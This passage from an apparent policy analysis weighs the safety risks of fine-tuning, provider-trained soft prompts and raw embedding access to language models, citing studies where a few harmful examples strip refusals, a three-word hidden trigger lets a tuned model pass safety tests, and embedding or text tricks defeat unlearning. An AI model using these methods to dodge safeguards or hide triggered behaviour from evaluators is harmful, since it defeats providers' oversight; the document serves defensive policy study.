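| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | 5.5 | 31.8 | 22.1 |

Ten harmful examples were enough to raise the rate to 88.8 percent, for under $0.20. The persona examples contained no harmful content, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. Mixing in refusals lowered the rate in every case, but never to its starting point.

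A policy brief on this work from Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), notes that the tuned model also complied with kinds of requests that were not in its training examples. Fine-tuning had apparently removed the model's guardrails without teaching it anything harmful. *DataShield* (2026) similarly finds that a model tuned on harmless data still recognizes harmful requests but is more compliant in general.

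Tuning on ordinary data may weaken newer models' refusals less. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 ordinary examples, and its average harm score on AdvBench was 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.01 before. The obedient persona had no effect on this model. But Qi and colleagues used about 50 times as much ordinary data, so the two results don't conflict. A dataset that Wang and colleagues built to weaken refusals raised the score to 2.82, although a content filter flagged none of its examples. Openly harmful data raised the score to 4.64, so screening the data limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

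Providers now test the tuned model too. OpenAI checks it in 13 categories, such as hate and illegal acts, and blocks it if too many replies in any category fail (OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*). Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, stops a training job if it finds harmful content in the data. If the job goes ahead, Microsoft evaluates the tuned model before the customer can deploy it.

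Hidden triggers can defeat such tests. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they ended with three secret words. The model gave the worst kind of reply to 63.3 percent of requests with the words and 4.2 percent of requests without them, which is close to the 1.8 percent rate before this training.

The tests can also block honest customers. In a forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer complained that a dataset had passed OpenAI's checks but later failed them with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had fixed the problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 tuned versions of two models, suggests that unstable safety scores are a more general problem.

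### What providers sell now

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will happen on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's guide describes fine-tuning with text examples, images, preferences and graded answers, but not soft prompts. Microsoft describes three similar kinds of fine-tuning for Azure.

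IBM, which used to sell soft prompts trained on customers' examples, has gone further than OpenAI. Customers who upgrade to version 2.3 of its watsonx.ai platform lose the soft prompts they had already deployed (Tripathy (2025), in *Watsonx.ai v2.3 is now generally available*).

Whether vector access adds much risk depends on what fine-tuning the provider already offers. If anyone can fine-tune the provider's best model, soft prompts may add little risk. OpenAI will soon offer no self-serve fine-tuning, so that comparison won't apply to it.

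### Text only

Text-only access gives developers instructions they can read, edit and try on another provider's model. Attackers can use every text jailbreak, but all of the provider's checks still work. Microsoft filters both prompts and replies by default, and OpenAI sorts requests to its newer models by risk.

### Soft prompts that the provider trains

If the provider trains the soft prompt, the customer gets the benefit of gradients without seeing the weights. An attacker could use the same service to get a jailbreak by uploading harmful examples for the provider to train on.

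The closest test is another experiment by Qi and colleagues, who compared ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 with prefix tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains extra vectors at every layer. With 100 harmful examples, the rate of worst-score replies rose from 0.3 percent to 42.4 percent under prefix tuning and 80.0 percent under full fine-tuning. With the obedient persona, prefix tuning had no effect, but full fine-tuning raised the rate to 72.1 percent. With ordinary instructions, however, the rate was higher under prefix tuning, at 24.8 percent compared with 16.1 percent. Soft prompts may therefore be harder to abuse than fine-tuning but no safer for honest customers. A soft prompt placed only at the input gives less control than prefix tuning, so its effects might be smaller.

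The provider can screen the training data, add examples of refusals to it, test the finished soft prompt, and read every typed request. It can also keep the vectors on its own servers, as IBM did. I see little added risk for a provider that already sells fine-tuning with the same checks.

### Customer vectors that the provider tests first

A provider could accept a soft prompt of fixed length from a customer, limit its size, and test it before use. Yang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement without the test. The customer can keep its training data private, which matters if the examples are medical records or insurance claims.

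The missing data is the main drawback for the provider. The provider can still test the vectors, filter the typed text and check replies, but a hidden trigger may get past all the tests.

If the weights are public, an attacker can also try vectors against the provider's likely tests before uploading any. If the weights are private and the model is unrelated to any public one, uploading vectors offers an attacker less than an unguarded fine-tuning service would, because the attacker has to do the optimization instead of the provider. An attack that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo took ten examples and no search.

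### A firm with 200 task variants

Suppose a firm needs 200 variants of a model with 8 billion parameters, each for a different type of document. Each variant handles 10,000 requests a day and needs 1,500 tokens of written instructions. These volumes are invented to illustrate where the costs arise.

With text only, the model has to process

200 × 10,000 × 1,500 = 3 billion instruction tokens a day

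A provider can avoid much of this work by storing its computations for repeated prompts. The firm has to maintain 200 sets of instructions, but its staff can read them and try them unchanged on the next model.

With soft prompts of 32 vectors, the length Yang and colleagues used in one test, the daily total falls by about 98 percent, to 64 million positions. If each vector has 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, all 200 soft prompts take up about 52 megabytes. By comparison, 200 sets of LoRA matrices with 174.6 million numbers per set, like the best ones in the object-detection tests, would take up about 70 gigabytes, and 200 full copies of the model would take up 3.2 terabytes. IBM advertised this saving when it explained that one unchanged model could serve different business needs.

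If the provider trains the soft prompts, the firm's main cost is data. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good examples for fine-tuning, and at that rate the firm needs 10,000. The provider must also train and test all 200 soft prompts again for each new model. If a harmless soft prompt fails the safety test 1 percent of the time, about two will fail in each round, and the chance that all 200 pass is

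0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent

If the weights are public, the firm can upload its own vectors and get the same savings without sharing its examples. If they are private, it has to search for vectors without gradients. Sun and colleagues used 8,000 calls per task, and at that rate 200 tasks would take 1.6 million calls. Under a limit of one call every five seconds, those calls would take 93 days, while an attacker looking for a single jailbreak could make 8,000 calls in 11 hours. Rate limits would therefore burden the firm far more than the attacker. Unless the weights are public, the firm would do better to let the provider train the soft prompts.

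### Whether images already open the same channel

A provider that accepts images or sound already lets customers make tiny changes to the input, so supporters of vector access can argue that an embedding interface would allow nothing new. The two have similar raw capacity. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 1.2 million bits, and 32 vectors of the size above have 2.1 million. Image attacks have also succeeded every time on several open models, so an encoder doesn't keep harmful vectors out.

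An image encoder still limits which vectors an attacker can produce. This limit seems to matter, since Gupta and colleagues' attacks transferred between models only when they bypassed the pixels. An embedding interface would remove this limit, the fixed color levels of an image file, and the moderator's chance to look at the picture.

Accepting images weakens any claim that a provider keeps its model safe by refusing continuous inputs. It doesn't show that free vectors would be as safe as images, and the argument doesn't apply to a model that accepts only text. A direct test would attack the same model through pixels and through free vectors, with the same number of queries and no gradients. None of the experiments so far has done this.

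### Unrestricted vectors

Free vectors offer developers the most flexibility, including uses that don't fit with testing in advance, such as attaching their own image encoder.

Attackers gain the same flexibility. In NVIDIA's product, a request must contain either text or vectors, but not both, so a text filter has nothing to examine in a vector request. The software may also report such a request as zero tokens long, so an operator who charges or limits customers by token would have to count the vectors separately. Checks on replies and limits on accounts still work.

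NVIDIA's product runs on a company's own servers, and the company has to turn on embedding input. If only its own staff can send embeddings, they could usually misuse the model more easily in other ways. A public service can't assume this about its users, and it would have fewer ways to notice an attack if it didn't test embeddings first.

### Access for safety researchers

If a model refuses every question about a dangerous virus, an evaluator can't tell from the refusals whether the model has the knowledge to answer. Fine-tuning could remove the refusals, but it might also teach the model something new. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so an evaluator can use one to test the model that the provider plans to release.

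Schwinn and colleagues proposed using embedding attacks to "interrogate" models, particularly those that are supposed to have forgotten something. However, the answer may come from the vectors rather than the model, as Chen and colleagues found with their questions about invented authors. This happened with all seven unlearning methods they tried. With up to 10,000 optimization steps, one or two vectors were enough to produce every answer on every model.

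A better test would keep the answers out of the optimization, as Schwinn and colleagues did. Researchers could also train a soft prompt on some questions, test it on others, and repeat the procedure on a similar model that never learned the material. If only the first model answers the test questions correctly, the knowledge probably came from its weights.

Testers can sometimes succeed without vectors. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that adding irrelevant Hindi text to the questions got around one unlearning method, and the model answered 57.3 percent of them correctly. But when testers use only text and find nothing, more doubt remains, because text searches often miss inputs that work.

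Most outside evaluators can currently only send queries and read replies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An embedding interface alone wouldn't help them much, because they also need gradients to find good vectors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends white-box access for the most accurate evaluations and describes two ways to reduce the risk of the weights being stolen. Evaluators can work at the company's offices, or the company can run the evaluators' calculations on its own servers so the weights never leave.

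A malicious or careless researcher could still leak a working jailbreak, but a leaked soft prompt is useless on the provider's public service if that service accepts only text. This makes researcher access much less risky than selling vector access to the public. The provider also learns about weaknesses it can try to fix before release.

### Identification, screening and revocation

OpenAI asks companies that build products on its models to assign each user a code, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole company (OpenAI's *Safety checks*). The codes are optional, and a blocked person may open another account. If OpenAI suspects abuse, it can also hold back a reply while it runs more checks. The table compares the five arrangements on such controls.

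| Arrangement | Who the provider can identify | What it can screen beforehand | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The account, and sometimes the individual user | Each typed prompt | Access for the user or account |
| Soft prompts trained by the provider | Also the customer who supplied the data | Training data, the finished soft prompt and each typed prompt | Also the soft prompt |
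| Uploaded vectors, tested first | The customer who uploaded them, but perhaps not whoever trained them | The vectors' behavior in tests and each typed prompt | Access and the stored vectors |
| Vetted researchers | Named people under contract | The people and their research plan | Their access |
| Unrestricted vectors | The account, and sometimes the individual user | Little beyond format and size | Access for the user or account |

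A practical advantage of stored soft prompts is that the provider can switch off a harmful one for everyone who uses it, although a slightly altered copy would need another test. A provider can delete a harmful fine-tuned model just as easily, but repairing either is hard. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains that a provider may not know which training examples caused the harm or how they changed the model. If a customer uploads vectors, the provider may never have seen the examples, so it can realistically only block the soft prompt or ask the customer to train another.
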